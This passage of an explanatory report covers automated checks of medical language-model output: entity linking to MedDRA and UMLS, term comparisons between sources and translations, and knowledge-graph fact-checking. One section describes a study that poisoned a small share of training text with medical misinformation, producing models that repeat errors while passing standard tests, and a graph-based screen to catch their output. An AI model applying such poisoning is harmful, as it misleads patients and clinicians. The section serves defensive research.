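| MonoLink (joint winner) | 39.8% | 78.3% |
| NoviceTrio (joint winner, second on score) | 34.9% | 67.5% |
| Embedding search with SapBERT, an existing model | 32.5% | 66.3% |
| Search for matching words | 12.0% | 13.3% |

The first three rows correspond to 33, 29 and 27 phrases out of 83. Mollá and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the top two teams, or between them and the SapBERT search.

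These scores are low partly because the organisers deliberately chose phrases with unfamiliar wording. In an earlier round with more familiar phrases, NoviceTrio had scored 77%, and two other teams had scored 79% but fell to about 20% in the final test. *A Hybrid System for Comprehensive and Consistent Automated MedDRA Coding* (Naskar, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the NoviceTrio team's paper, reports that 31% of the phrases in the earlier round appeared word for word in the training data, compared with none in the final test.

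The scoring was also strict, since MedDRA has many lowest level terms that mean nearly the same thing and only one of them counted as right. Naskar and colleagues mention that it is difficult to choose between "Night sweats" and "Night sweat". In an example from *Team MonoLink at the ALTA Shared Task 2025* (Douglas, 2025), six of the top ten candidates belonged to the same UMLS concept, urinary retention. Confusing such terms does little harm to a check that compares preferred terms or UMLS concepts, so the linkers may be more useful than their scores suggest. Even so, Douglas considers MonoLink too inaccurate to use without human oversight.

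Most of MonoLink's errors seem to come from choosing among candidates rather than finding them. In a development test on 486 less common or longer phrases, the right concept was among the candidates 94% of the time, whereas matching by spelling alone would have found it 77% of the time. On a subset of those phrases, however, the final first choice was the right MedDRA term only 36% of the time, and 23% without Gemini 2.5 Pro, the language model that made the final ranking. Two rounds of ranking by commercial language models also raised Naskar and colleagues' first-choice score in the final test from 19% to 35%.

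*AskGLP1* (Xue, Somani and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent result for MedDRA. They collected accounts of Ozempic and similar drugs from Reddit and WebMD, and linked the side effects and people's reasons for taking the drugs to MedDRA. For each phrase, an embedding model retrieved ten of 82,124 lowest level terms. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, then read the phrase in its original sentences and chose one term or none. Its choice agreed with human annotators for 96 of 100 side effects and 89 of 100 reasons.

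The contrast with ALTA's 40% does not mean that linkers improved that much in a year. Xue and colleagues drew their test phrases from ordinary posts, where common complaints such as nausea dominate. They scored agreement on preferred terms, so near-synonyms under the same preferred term counted as correct. The annotators also chose from the same ten candidates as the model, so if the right term was missing and both chose "none", the answer counted as correct. When they counted every missing term as an error, the figure for reasons fell from 89 to 81.

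The 96% also doesn't measure how well the model detects side effects. In a separate test on Reddit posts, the model found 78% of the side effects that annotators marked, and 12% of the ones it extracted were wrong. Multiplying 0.78 by 0.96 suggests that the system finds and correctly codes about 75% of the side effects in the posts.

### How errors compound

A check often has to link several terms in the same answer. If a linker handles each term correctly with probability *r*, and its errors are independent, it links all *n* terms correctly with probability *rⁿ*. At scispaCy's recall of 0.67, an answer with five terms comes out fully right only 13.5% of the time:

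0.67⁵ ≈ 0.135

Better linkers also lose a good deal over five terms:

| Share of terms linked correctly | All five linked correctly |
|---|---|
| 0.67 (scispaCy's recall) | 13.5% |
| 0.75 (AskGLP1, detection and coding together) | 24% |
| 0.86 (BELXTR, diseases in abstracts) | 47% |
| 0.96 (AskGLP1, coding of side effects only) | 82% |

To get all five right in nine answers out of ten, a linker would need to handle about 98% of terms correctly.

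Linking errors are unlikely to be fully independent. An answer in textbook language may be easy to link, while one full of slang may cause several failures. This clustering makes fully linked answers more common than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where either all of an answer's terms link correctly or none do, a recall of 0.67 would mean that 67% of answers are fully linked. The average number of correct links per answer is about 3.4 out of five whether or not errors cluster.

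Some linkers also link mentions interdependently by design. LongBEL keeps a list of the concepts it has already chosen in a document and uses that list when linking each new mention. This helps it treat repeated terms consistently, but an early mistake can spread to later mentions. To limit this, Remaki and colleagues trained it with lists that contained a model's own mistakes instead of perfect answers.

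Comparing a source with a summary adds another chance of error, because the linker has to link the term correctly in both texts. If its recall is 0.67 and its errors are independent, it would succeed in both for only 45% of shared terms (0.67²). But if both texts use the same words, the linker may well make the same mistake twice, and the two entries would match even though both are wrong.

### How often human coders disagree

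The accuracy figures above are measured against codes chosen by people, but trained coders often disagree. In *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials*, Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche (2012) reviewed the research and found only one study that compared coders. In that study, two experienced coders who were new to MedDRA independently coded 260 events from a clinical trial and chose different preferred terms for 12% of them. At a higher level of the hierarchy they differed on only about 5%, so many of the disagreements were between related terms. In a larger sample of 1,640 events, a medical committee judged about 10% of the codes to be inaccurate.

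Agreement is much lower for difficult reports. Garmann, Samdal and colleagues (2025), in *Strategies and Challenges in Coding Ambiguous Information Using MedDRA®*, gave 26 Norwegian drug safety officers 11 real reports chosen for their ambiguity. Only 36% of the answers matched the standard answer exactly. Another 30% replaced a standard term with a different one, 18% left out a term, and 6% added an unnecessary one. The researchers dropped a twelfth report from the survey because they could not agree on its answer.

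Errors compound for people too, which partly explains the 36%. The 11 standard answers contain 32 terms, or about three each. One patient's description of low mood and tiredness required five: "Depressed mood", "Mood swings", "Somnolence", "Fatigue" and "Asthenia". If coders had an independent 71% chance of getting each term right, they would get all three right about 36% of the time. This is a rough guide, since the number of terms per answer varied from one to five.

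Studies of SNOMED CT show similar disagreement. *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT* reports that two annotators fully agreed with each other and with a reference standard on 21.6% of the pieces of text they coded. It also cites a study in which three professional coding companies chose the same concepts 33% of the time. In another, three physicians fully agreed on 44% of codes with one search tool and 53% with a different one, so the search tool may influence coders' choices.

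*Validating a Framework for Coding Patient-Reported Health Information* reports a much higher figure. A reviewer from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examined existing MedDRA codes for 3,234 descriptions in patients' own words and considered 97% of the codes appropriate. This task was easier than coding from scratch because a reviewer can accept any defensible code, whereas two independent coders agree only if they choose the same one.

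A linker tested against a single reference code can therefore lose points for a reasonable answer. It can also lose points because the reference is wrong. Douglas corrected 99 of the 5,049 labels in the ALTA training and validation data, including one that coded "mood swings" as "Pain in fingers". For the final ALTA test, annotators could see suggestions from several linking models, including SapBERT. This may have favoured linkers that make similar choices, such as the SapBERT search in the table above.

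Coding errors can also hide harm. Schroll and colleagues describe a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents, in which "emotional lability" referred only to patients with suicidal tendencies. A linker trained to reproduce such codes would repeat the error, and a test against the same codes would count the error as correct.

### Setting the acceptance threshold

Many linkers score each candidate and accept the best one only if its score reaches a threshold. Suppose a model's answer mentions "Halvorsen's neuropathy", a disease it has made up. With a low threshold, the linker might accept the general term "Neuropathy", and the check would miss the invented disease. A higher threshold would prevent this, but might also reject the link between "can't keep anything down" and "Vomiting". If the check flags every phrase without an accepted entry, it then raises a false alarm on a correct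 statement about vomiting.

The trade-off reverses if the check ignores phrases it can't link. Raising the threshold then leaves more wrong statements unchecked, which increases misses, but it also reduces the false alarms that wrong links cause. A developer therefore has to choose the threshold together with a rule for unlinked phrases. A third option is to send these phrases to a reviewer, which takes time but doesn't treat a failed link as evidence that the statement is right or wrong.

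*Automated Generation of Custom MedDRA Queries Using SafeTerm Medical Map* (2025) shows how strongly a threshold can affect results. SafeTerm takes a topic such as insomnia and retrieves all the related preferred terms in MedDRA. This differs from linking a single mention, which usually has one right answer, but it involves the same kind of similarity score. The researchers compared its results with lists that FDA reviewers had made for 104 topics:

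| Similarity threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.09 |

The best threshold also varied by topic, from 0.55 for cancers to 0.85 for palpitations. A single threshold for the whole vocabulary will therefore be too strict for some terms and too loose for others.

AskGLP1 has no numerical threshold for accepting a term, because GPT-6 Luna can answer "none". In all 11 of its errors on people's reasons for taking a drug, it chose a term where the annotators chose none. The right concept was missing from the candidates in five of these cases, and the phrase did not name a specific medical concept in the other six. The models that chose ICPC-2 codes for Brazilian search terms also tended to pick a code when they should have left the answer blank.

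### The model inside the check

Most linkers contain at least one trained model, so a check that uses a linker can fail even if the vocabulary has no errors. Tanna and Jindal say their concept score is computed "without a model in the loop", meaning that no language model judges whether the concepts match. But scispaCy uses a trained model to find the mentions. If that model misses a drug name, the name has no effect on the score, whether or not the drug was the right one.

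A linker that does well on one kind of text may do less well on another. BELXTR was more accurate than an older linker, BELHD, on the usual disease test sets and on one of the two chemical test sets. But BELHD did slightly better on diseases and chemicals when both linked mentions that other software had found in a different collection. A developer should therefore test a linker on the kind of text it will check, including phrases that were not in its training data.

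The linker may also repeat a mistake made by the model that wrote the answer if the two are the same or closely related. Suppose a model misreads "PET" in a note and writes a summary about petechial haemorrhage. If a similar model then links the note and misreads the abbreviation in the same way, the note and the summary will appear to agree. A different kind of linker might still make this mistake, but there is less reason to expect it.

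Linking with a language model can also make a check harder to repeat. When Xue and colleagues ran the same coding step twice on 1,000 phrases, the results differed for 3.2% of them. A developer can make the check auditable by saving the original phrase, the candidates, the chosen entry, and the versions of the linker and the vocabulary. AskGLP1 keeps each phrase with its source sentences, and a program confirms that the wording appears in them.

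## Comparing the terms in a source with those in the output

When a model translates, summarises or extracts data from a document, its output may mention only the drugs and symptoms that the document mentions. Software can collect the vocabulary terms in both texts and flag every term it finds in only one.

### The check as a set difference

Let *S* be the set of concept identifiers that the software finds in the source, and *O* the set that it finds in the output. The check computes two differences:

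- *S* ∖ *O* contains the terms in the source but not in the output, which may be omissions.
- *O* ∖ *S* contains the terms in the output but not in the source, which may be inventions.

Suppose a doctor reports, "A woman taking Lipitor and warfarin developed muscle pain and nausea." The model's version reads, "A woman taking atorvastatin and heparin developed myalgia and liver failure." After linking, the sets are:

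*S* = {atorvastatin, warfarin, Myalgia, Nausea}

*O* = {atorvastatin, heparin, Myalgia, Hepatic failure}

The differences are:

*S* ∖ *O* = {warfarin, Nausea}

*O* ∖ *S* = {heparin, Hepatic failure}

Lipitor matches atorvastatin because a drug dictionary links the trade name to the generic one, and "muscle pain" matches "myalgia" because MedDRA puts both under the same preferred term. If the model swaps warfarin for heparin, the software flags one term in the source and one in the output, so it has two chances to catch the error. It has only one chance if the model adds or drops a drug.

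How to treat the flags depends on the task. A translation should keep everything, so a term found in only the source or only the output is suspect. A summary is meant to omit things, so flagging source terms missing from the output is useful only for terms that the summary must include, such as allergies. In extraction, every term the model enters should be in the source, and an omission matters only if the form has a field for it.

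The sets record only which terms appear. If the source reads "stopped warfarin and started heparin" and the output swaps the drugs, both sets are {warfarin, heparin} and the comparison misses the error. It can miss errors in negation for the same reason. Linking errors also cause false alarms when the software recognises a shared term in only one of the texts.

*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes a system that checks a summary against the patient's electronic record, with separate comparisons for numbers and the order of events. The first would flag a creatinine level (a measure of kidney function) of 1.2 mg/dL in the summary if the record has 2.1. The second checks details such as whether doctors removed a breathing tube before or after they moved the patient to a ward. A comparison of term sets would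 miss errors in either.

### Japanese safety reports in English

Drug companies receive reports of suspected side effects from many countries, and their safety staff need to be able to read them. In *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024) trained a model to turn Japanese reports into English narratives and built a term comparison to check the results. The researchers came from Harvard and the drug company GSK, which paid for the work. *Scientific Reports* published the study in 2025, but the figures below are from the revised preprint of September 2024.

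The model was mt5-xl, which is old and small by current standards. The researchers fine-tuned it on general translation examples and on reports from a collection of 131,037 reports in Japanese, Spanish, French and German. It then translated 210 Japanese cases, split evenly between vaccines, general medicines and specialised products such as cancer drugs. Two drug safety experts independently reviewed each translation, and a senior expert settled any disagreement. The reviewers marked a type of error as present if it occurred at least once in a case.

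| Error in the model's translation | Cases, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Wrong or missing adverse event, or wrong outcome | 149 (71%) |
| Wrong date or time | 135 (64%) |
| Nonsensical phrase | 135 (64%) |
| Wrong drug name or drug information | 127 (60%) |
| Contradiction | 86 (41%) |
| Wrong dosage | 34 (16%) |

The preprint's main text gives slightly lower rates for some of these errors, such as 66% for adverse events. The experts considered only 73 of the translations (35%) clinically accurate. A current model would probably do much better, but these translations contained many errors for the check to detect.

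The check works as follows:

1. Software searches both texts for drug names, using GSK's own drug dictionary, and for adverse events, using MedDRA's preferred terms.
2. It treats a trade name and its generic name as a match.
3. It lists the terms that appear in only one text.
4. If there are any, the case leaves normal processing and goes to a person or to further software for correction.

The search uses regular expressions, which are fixed patterns of characters, so it needs no trained linker. However, it finds only the spellings in the dictionaries.

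The researchers tested the check on a random sample of 20 of the 210 cases. It flagged every drug name that the experts had marked as invented.

The comparison could still miss a misspelled drug name. If the translation contains only the misspelling, the software finds the drug in the source but not in the output, and raises a flag. But a set contains each term only once, however often it appears in the text. So if the translation spells the name correctly in one sentence and wrongly in another, the correct spelling matches the source and the software doesn't flag the misspelling.

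The same design misses an invented drug name that a model adds to a translation. If a model adds "Zelvorin", for example, the name is in no dictionary, so it never enters *O*. The check would flag the translation only if Zelvorin had replaced a real drug from the source. To catch an added name, a developer would need software that recognises words that look like drug names, and would then flag any that aren't in the dictionary.

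### How much a perfect score on 20 cases can show

The text of the preprint doesn't state how many invented names the 20 cases contained, and the strength of the result depends on that number. Suppose the check misses each invented name with probability *m*, independently of the others. It will then catch all *n* names with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that would still give a perfect score 5% of the time is

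*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence.

| Invented names, all caught | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

If each case had one invented name, the check could miss about one in seven such names and still produce this result. Several names from the same case would be weaker evidence than the table suggests, because whatever hides one may hide the others.

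A developer can make a larger test with little effort by putting wrong drug names into correct translations. But these artificial errors may be easier to catch than real ones, especially if the wrong names come from the same dictionary that the check uses.

The preprint's text also gives no false alarm rate for drug names, so it is hard to tell how many correct translations a reviewer would have to read for each invented drug the check finds.

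### Errors that must never pass

Hakim and colleagues treat an invented drug name as a "never event", a term they borrow from hospital safety. NHS England's *Never Events framework* defines these as incidents that are "wholly preventable" because strong national safeguards exist and every healthcare provider should have adopted them. Calling an invented drug name a never event therefore implies that such safeguards exist, as well as that the harm is serious.

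Many of the events on the NHS list don't meet this definition. NHS England's *Evolving our approach to patient safety* describes a review that found many lack barriers strong enough to make them wholly preventable. Marshall's *Medical errors* (2026) reports that the NHS recorded 403 never events between April 2025 and March 2026, including cases where surgeons left needles inside patients.

A drug-name check offers a similarly narrow guarantee. As long as the software runs correctly, no translation with an unmatched dictionary name will pass without further review. A wrong drug can still pass, so the preprint's abstract goes too far when it describes the guardrails as "eliminating the occurrence of key errors". If a company translates 100,000 reports a year and the model invents a drug in 2% of them, a check that misses only 1% of those errors would still let 20 reports through.

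Running the check before a person reads the translation is still useful because, as Hakim and colleagues point out, a reviewer who corrects an invented claim may later remember it as true.

The check was also more useful than the model's own uncertainty. The researchers measured the model's uncertainty about each token it wrote and averaged this over each case. Translations that the experts judged clinically accurate tended to have higher uncertainty than inaccurate ones, so the model's confidence would have been a poor guide to which translations needed review.

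### Why drug names match better than symptoms

The comparison worked much less well for adverse events. Hakim and colleagues ran it on the human translations in GSK's database, where they expected nearly every term to match, but in many cases a large share of the adverse events had no match in the other text. The researchers suggest that this is because the names of adverse events contain more ordinary words.

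Some of those flags may have been right. When bilingual experts compared the human translations with the Japanese reports, they found that only 29 of the 210 had nothing added or missing. Unmatched terms in the other 181 could reflect real differences in content, so the human translations are a poor baseline for counting false alarms.

Generic drug names are easy to match because the World Health Organization requires each one to be unique and distinctive in sound and spelling. According to *INN* (2018), an article from the World Customs Organization, a generic name also must not be easy to confuse with a trade name or a disease that the drug may treat, so a sentence that contains "atorvastatin" is almost certainly about that drug.

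Nobody designs the words for symptoms this way, so a search for MedDRA's preferred terms will miss many of them. In the warfarin example, it would miss "muscle pain" and raise a false alarm about myalgia. Adding MedDRA's lowest level terms would help with common synonyms, but not with the unfamiliar wording that many linkers also miss.

Drug names can cause false alarms too. If the source mentions atorvastatin and a summary mentions "a statin", the names don't match, although the summary is accurate. Trade names also vary between countries, so the dictionary has to include those used where the reports come from.

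### Checking prescriptions against a medication catalogue

Amazon Pharmacy built an earlier check, MEDIC, that compares texts field by field, so it keeps some of the information that a set of terms loses. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which turns a prescriber's instructions into clear directions for the patient. If a technician types "once daily" for methotrexate where the prescriber wrote "once weekly", the patient could die. Comparing drug names would miss this error because both versions name the same drug.

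MEDIC first uses rules to tidy the prescriber's text. A small language model, DistilBERT, then extracts the parts of the direction. In "take one tablet by mouth once daily for pain", these parts are the verb (take), the dose (one tablet), the route (by mouth), the frequency (once daily) and extra information (for pain). Finally, software fills in certain missing parts from a medication catalogue and assembles the new direction.

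The catalogue combines RxNorm, NLM's vocabulary of drug names, with a drug directory from the FDA and Amazon's own records, which pharmacists and technicians maintain. For each drug, it lists the parts that a direction needs and, for some of them, the expected value. If an extracted value conflicts with the catalogue, such as the verb "apply" for a tablet, MEDIC stops and makes no suggestion. It also stops in other cases, such as when the frequency is missing or the model finds two doses.

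These rules blocked a suggestion for roughly 20% of 1,200 test prescriptions. Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with a model that they had fine-tuned on 1.5 million past directions and that always gave an answer. Over all the prescriptions, the fine-tuned model made 1.51 times as many errors as MEDIC, counting only those that a pharmacist would have had to send back. On the prescriptions that MEDIC answered, the fine-tuned model made 0.58 times as many, so MEDIC's advantage came from stopping on difficult cases.

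A second function compares the prescriber's direction with the one a technician typed. MEDIC extracts the parts of both and flags any that differ, which would catch the change from weekly to daily methotrexate. In a test on past errors that pharmacists had caught, it flagged 95.1%. It did less well on wrong verbs and dose forms, mainly because of gaps in the catalogue. Because the test included only directions with these known errors, it doesn't measure how often MEDIC flags correct directions or catches errors that pharmacists overlooked. Pais and colleagues acknowledge that results in daily use differed from the 95.1%.

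When Amazon Pharmacy put the whole system into use, pharmacists had to send back 33% fewer direction errors (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%). This was a before-and-after comparison with an older system, so other changes at the pharmacy may have contributed. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the catalogue from that of better suggestions.

MEDIC's task is much narrower than translating a whole safety report. It handles only directions with one value for each part, and most parts have a short list of possible values. Such directions make up over 98% of Amazon's prescriptions. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a review of research on drug safety, suggests that such limited tasks may be easier to put into practice than fully automated judgements about side effects.

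### Correcting terms in Swedish translations

A vocabulary can also supply the right term when a translation has the wrong one. Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English–Swedish Medical Question Answering* for 10,363 medical exam questions that GPT-5.4 had translated into Swedish. They built a term base, a list of English terms with their accepted Swedish equivalents, from sources including the Swedish drug register, Swedish subject headings for medicine and a Swedish version of ICD-10.

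The term base has 127,505 entries in two levels. About half are preferred terms from trusted sources, and software may require a translation to be changed to match them if the English term has only one meaning. The rest serve only as hints. Of the unambiguous preferred terms that applied to GPT-5.4's translations, 95.2% already appeared in the expected Swedish form.

The researchers were cautious about the remainder, because a missing term often means only that the translator chose a valid synonym. The software repairs a missing term only if the English word is still in the Swedish text. Every proposed edit also has to pass a set of fixed rules. An edit fails if, for instance, it loses a number from the English question or removes a Swedish term the software has already verified. Three language models then vote on whether to accept the edit, unless it restores a missing unit of measurement.

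Results were again better for drug names than for other terms. Claude Opus 5.5, which had no part in the edits, compared a sample of the edited text with the earlier text without knowing which was which.

| Type of edit | Edits accepted | Edits reviewed | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug name replaced by software | 156 | 14 | 100% | 0% |
| Other term from the term base, edited by a model | 159 | 22 | 64% | 32% |

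The drug edits were easy because software made them only where the English and Swedish names differed by small spelling changes, as in "vancomycin" and "vankomycin". There were also only 14 of them, so even with no failures, up to 19% of such edits could still be harmful by the formula above. The other edits failed more often, even though the replacements came from a respected source and the judges had approved them. An accepted Swedish term for an English word can still be wrong in a particular sentence, and the researchers had to protect 33 established clinical expressions from replacement by more literal ones.

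In a larger review of whole questions, Opus 5.5 rated the earlier text better for none of the 40 questions edited only by software and for 18 of the 160 edited by a model. The upper limit on the rate for model edits was 17%, above the 10% that Molavi and colleagues had set in advance as acceptable, so they left those edits out of their final benchmark and kept only the software's corrections to drug names and missing units.

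## Checking claims against recorded relations

The sentence "Metformin treats severe kidney failure" names a real drug and a real condition, so both terms pass an existence check. If the source mentions both, the sentence also passes a comparison of its terms with the source's. But it is dangerously false, because doctors use metformin for type 2 diabetes and avoid it in patients with severe kidney failure. To catch such an error, software has to check the relation between the terms. It can do this with a knowledge graph, a collection of triples that it can search or follow from fact to fact.

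### From a sentence to a triple

The check works as follows:

1. A language model splits the text into simple claims and writes each as a triple.
2. A linker gives the subject and object their concept identifiers, and matches the relation to one that the graph uses.
3. Software searches the graph for the triple.
4. If the triple is missing, software searches for a record that conflicts with it.

Suppose a small graph contains only these two triples:

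(metformin, may treat, type 2 diabetes)

(metformin, contraindicated in, severe kidney failure)

Three claims would then give three different results:

| Claim | What the search finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Metformin treats type 2 diabetes | The same triple | Supported |
| Metformin treats severe kidney failure | A conflicting triple | Contradicted |
| An appendectomy treats appendicitis | Nothing | No record |

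The third claim is true because an appendectomy removes an inflamed appendix. Large graphs have such gaps too. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) found no path from appendicitis to appendectomy in the UMLS.

To recognise the conflict in the second row, software needs a rule that a drug can't both treat a condition and be contraindicated in it. Alber and colleagues wrote a list of such rules for one graph but left it out of their main experiments, because writing rules by hand would be impractical for graphs with many kinds of relation.

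Splitting the text into triples can also introduce errors. *GraphMERT* (2025) points out that a triple can be malformed even when the fact is in the text. For example, the UMLS records that a beta-receptor is part of the plasma membrane, the outer layer of a cell. If the model swaps the subject and object, the triple wrongly lists the membrane as part of the receptor.

A claim may also combine several conditions, such as a drug, a dose and an age group, and is true only if all the conditions hold. *When Verification Fails* (2026) tested language models on scientific claims of this kind and found that the models accepted too many, which is consistent with their checking only the most prominent condition.

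### Following paths through a graph

If the graph has no direct triple, software can look for a path through other concepts. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, built a system called FAITH that does this. GPT-4o extracts the claims from an answer, and software links their terms to the UMLS and finds the shortest path between them. It then measures how similar the relations on the path are to the relation in the claim. For a path *p* with *m* links and a claim *t*, the similarity is

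*S*(*p*, *t*) = (1/*m*) × [cos(*r*₁, *r*) + … + cos(*r*ₘ, *r*)]

Here *r* is the embedding of the claim's relation, and *r*₁ to *r*ₘ are the embeddings of the relations on the path. FAITH lowers the score if the path is long or runs through very general concepts, which connect to almost everything. Such path scores can also be used as training rewards.

Twenty British clinicians rated answers to 16 medical questions, and their ratings correlated with FAITH's scores at 0.70. The clinicians also marked the most incorrect claim in each flawed answer. FAITH identified these claims with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59, so it missed about four in ten. In 84% of the flawed answers, though, the marked claim was among the five that FAITH scored lowest.

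If FAITH can't link the terms in a claim, it labels the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score. This avoids penalising an answer for a gap in the UMLS, but it means that a disease the model invented doesn't lower the score. The results also depend on the quality of the graph. FAITH did worse when the researchers deleted a random 20% of the concepts, and when they added false links equal in number to 20% of the existing ones.

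### False or merely unrecorded

If a search finds nothing, the claim may be false, or nobody may have recorded it. Under the closed-world assumption, software treats every unrecorded claim as false. Under the open-world assumption, it rejects a claim only if a record contradicts it. For evidence *E* and a claim with parts *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, *When Verification Fails* defines the two rules in this way:

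- Closed world: accept the claim if and only if *E* supports every part *c*ᵢ.
- Open world: reject the claim if and only if *E* explicitly contradicts it.

Under the open-world assumption, a missing path isn't evidence that a claim is false. *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), finds that people routinely treat it as evidence when they interpret path scores, and calls this the field's most persistent problem of meaning.

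Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 900 are true and 100 are false. Suppose also that the graph records 60% of the true claims and contradicts 20% of the false ones, and that the linker makes no mistakes.

| Assumption | False claims caught | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed world | 100 | 0 | 360 |
| Open world | 20 | 80 | 0 |

Let *c* be the share of true claims that the graph records, and *k* the share of false claims that it contradicts. The closed-world rule wrongly flags a share 1 − *c* of true claims, and the open-world rule misses a share 1 − *k* of false ones. *k* is likely to be small, because medical graphs record very few negative facts. Alber and colleagues mention relations such as "contraindicated in" as the exception.

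A developer can also report unrecorded claims separately. In the example, the software would mark 540 claims as supported, 20 as contradicted and 440 as having no record. To find the remaining 80 false claims, a reviewer would have to read those 440, almost half of the output. *LLMpedia* (2026) uses three similar verdicts to check what a language model has written about encyclopedia subjects. It instructs the judge, also a language model, never to count missing evidence as refutation. A judge that did so would inflate the rate of false claims.

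Language models seem to make this mistake. In *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (2026), a model received lists of relations from PrimeKG, a medical knowledge graph, and judged whether a given relation held. With complete lists, it accepted 91% of the true relations and rejected 91% of the false ones. With the lists cut to 12 entries, it accepted only 48% of the true relations and rejected 95% of the false ones.

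The short lists were particularly harmful for questions about side effects. PrimeKG lists a median of 43 side effects per drug, so the one being asked about was usually missing from the short list, and the model did worse with that list than with none. Warning the model that the list might be incomplete helped with only one of the three types of question.

A rule that requires support from text can also reject correct claims. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes a system in which a language model fills gaps in a graph, and software admits a new triple only if a retrieved passage supports it. Between 24% and 50% of the rejected triples were correct.

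Text and graphs can partly compensate for each other's weaknesses. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) gives the example of a badly chosen passage that supports the claim "aspirin is safe for children with viral infections". A graph can reveal the error if it records the link between aspirin and Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness in children. MedRAGChecker therefore combines a score from the text with one from a graph.

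### Screening the output of a poisoned model

Alber and colleagues used a knowledge graph to catch harmful statements from models whose training data had been deliberately poisoned with false information. They replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a popular collection of training text, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered data were more likely to repeat medical errors but did as well as clean models on standard tests.

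Telling a poisoned model to follow the best medical evidence did not significantly reduce the harm, nor did giving it relevant research abstracts or training it further on medical questions. The models tested were small and had not been trained to follow instructions, so these remedies might work better on current chatbots.

The screening algorithm checks each passage in four steps:

1. GPT-4 extracts the medical claims as triples.
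2. An embedding model called MedCPT finds the closest concepts and relations in BIOS, a graph with 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triples. If there is an exact match, software ignores the inexact ones.
3. Software searches BIOS for the resulting triple and treats the claim as false if it isn't there.
4. If the claim contains a negation, software reverses the result.

The software must reverse the lookup result for negated claims because embedding models tend to match a negative relation to its positive counterpart. For example, "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" becomes (aspirin, may treat, hemorrhagic stroke). BIOS has no such triple, so the lookup returns "false", and the software correctly reverses this to "true".

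But the same step would accept the denial of any fact missing from the graph. If the graph had no link between appendectomy and appendicitis, the claim "an appendectomy does not treat appendicitis" would pass as true. So for negative claims, the closed-world assumption causes missed errors instead of false alarms.

The algorithm caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, with an F1 of 85.7%. The paper's supplement gives its precision as 80.3%, which is consistent with those two figures. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, report a precision of 81.3%, but that would make the F1 86.3%. They may have copied the wrong number, since 81.3% appears in the supplement as the recall for individual triples.

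None of these figures shows how many harmless passages the algorithm flagged, but the supplement also gives an accuracy of 78.1%, which is enough to work it out. Let *h* be the share of test passages that were harmful. The misses make up 0.081*h* of all passages, and the false alarms make up

0.919*h* × (1/0.803 − 1) ≈ 0.225*h*

Together they must equal the 21.9% of passages that the algorithm got wrong, so *h* is about 0.71. False alarms were then about 16% of all passages. Only about 29% of passages were harmless, so the algorithm flagged more than half of the harmless ones.

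The same calculation works for a test in which the researchers replaced BIOS with the UMLS. The last two columns and the bottom row below are calculated from the published figures, except for the bottom row's recall, which is 100% by definition.

| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 | Harmless passages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS | 91.9% | 80.3% | 85.7% | about 56% |
| UMLS | 94.5% | 72.1% | 81.8% | about 92% |
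| Flag every passage | 100% | about 71% | about 83% | 100% |

The UMLS had the higher recall because it lacks most of the relations the check needs. Alber and colleagues estimate that it contains only about 11% of the true, harmless ones, so the algorithm rejected almost everything. Its F1 was slightly lower than that of flagging every passage, and even BIOS beat that baseline by only about two points.

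False alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where harmful passages should be much rarer. If 50 of 1,000 passages were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the algorithm would catch 46 of them but also flag more than 530 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be right.

The researchers also tested the lookup alone, using triples taken directly from the graph and scrambling some of them to make false claims. This test involved no extraction from text, and no true claims were missing from the graph. The F1 was 99.3%, so most of the errors on real passages must come from extracting the claims, matching them to the graph, or gaps in the graph.

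BIOS is also a different kind of authority from MedDRA or SNOMED CT because software compiled it from research papers. An error in those papers, or in how the software processed them, could make a false claim look supported.

### Checking and revising descriptions of genes

A check can also send its findings back to the model so that it can revise its answer. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GeneAgent*, do this for gene sets, which are groups of genes that may work together in a cell. Their system uses a 2023 version of GPT-4 and works in a loop:

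1. GPT-4 names the process that the genes share and writes an explanation.
2. It turns the name into claims. One example is that ERBB2, KRAS and several other genes are involved in signalling through receptor tyrosine kinases, a family of proteins that pass signals into the cell.
3. A checking agent uses the gene names to query expert-maintained databases and retrieves the functions recorded for those genes.
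4. The agent compares each claim with the records and labels it "supported", "partially supported" or "refuted".
5. GPT-4 keeps or revises the name and adjusts the explanation to match. The agent then checks the explanation in the same way, along with the name again, before GPT-4 writes the final version.

The system can query 18 databases. In tests, the researchers blocked any database that contained the expected answers.

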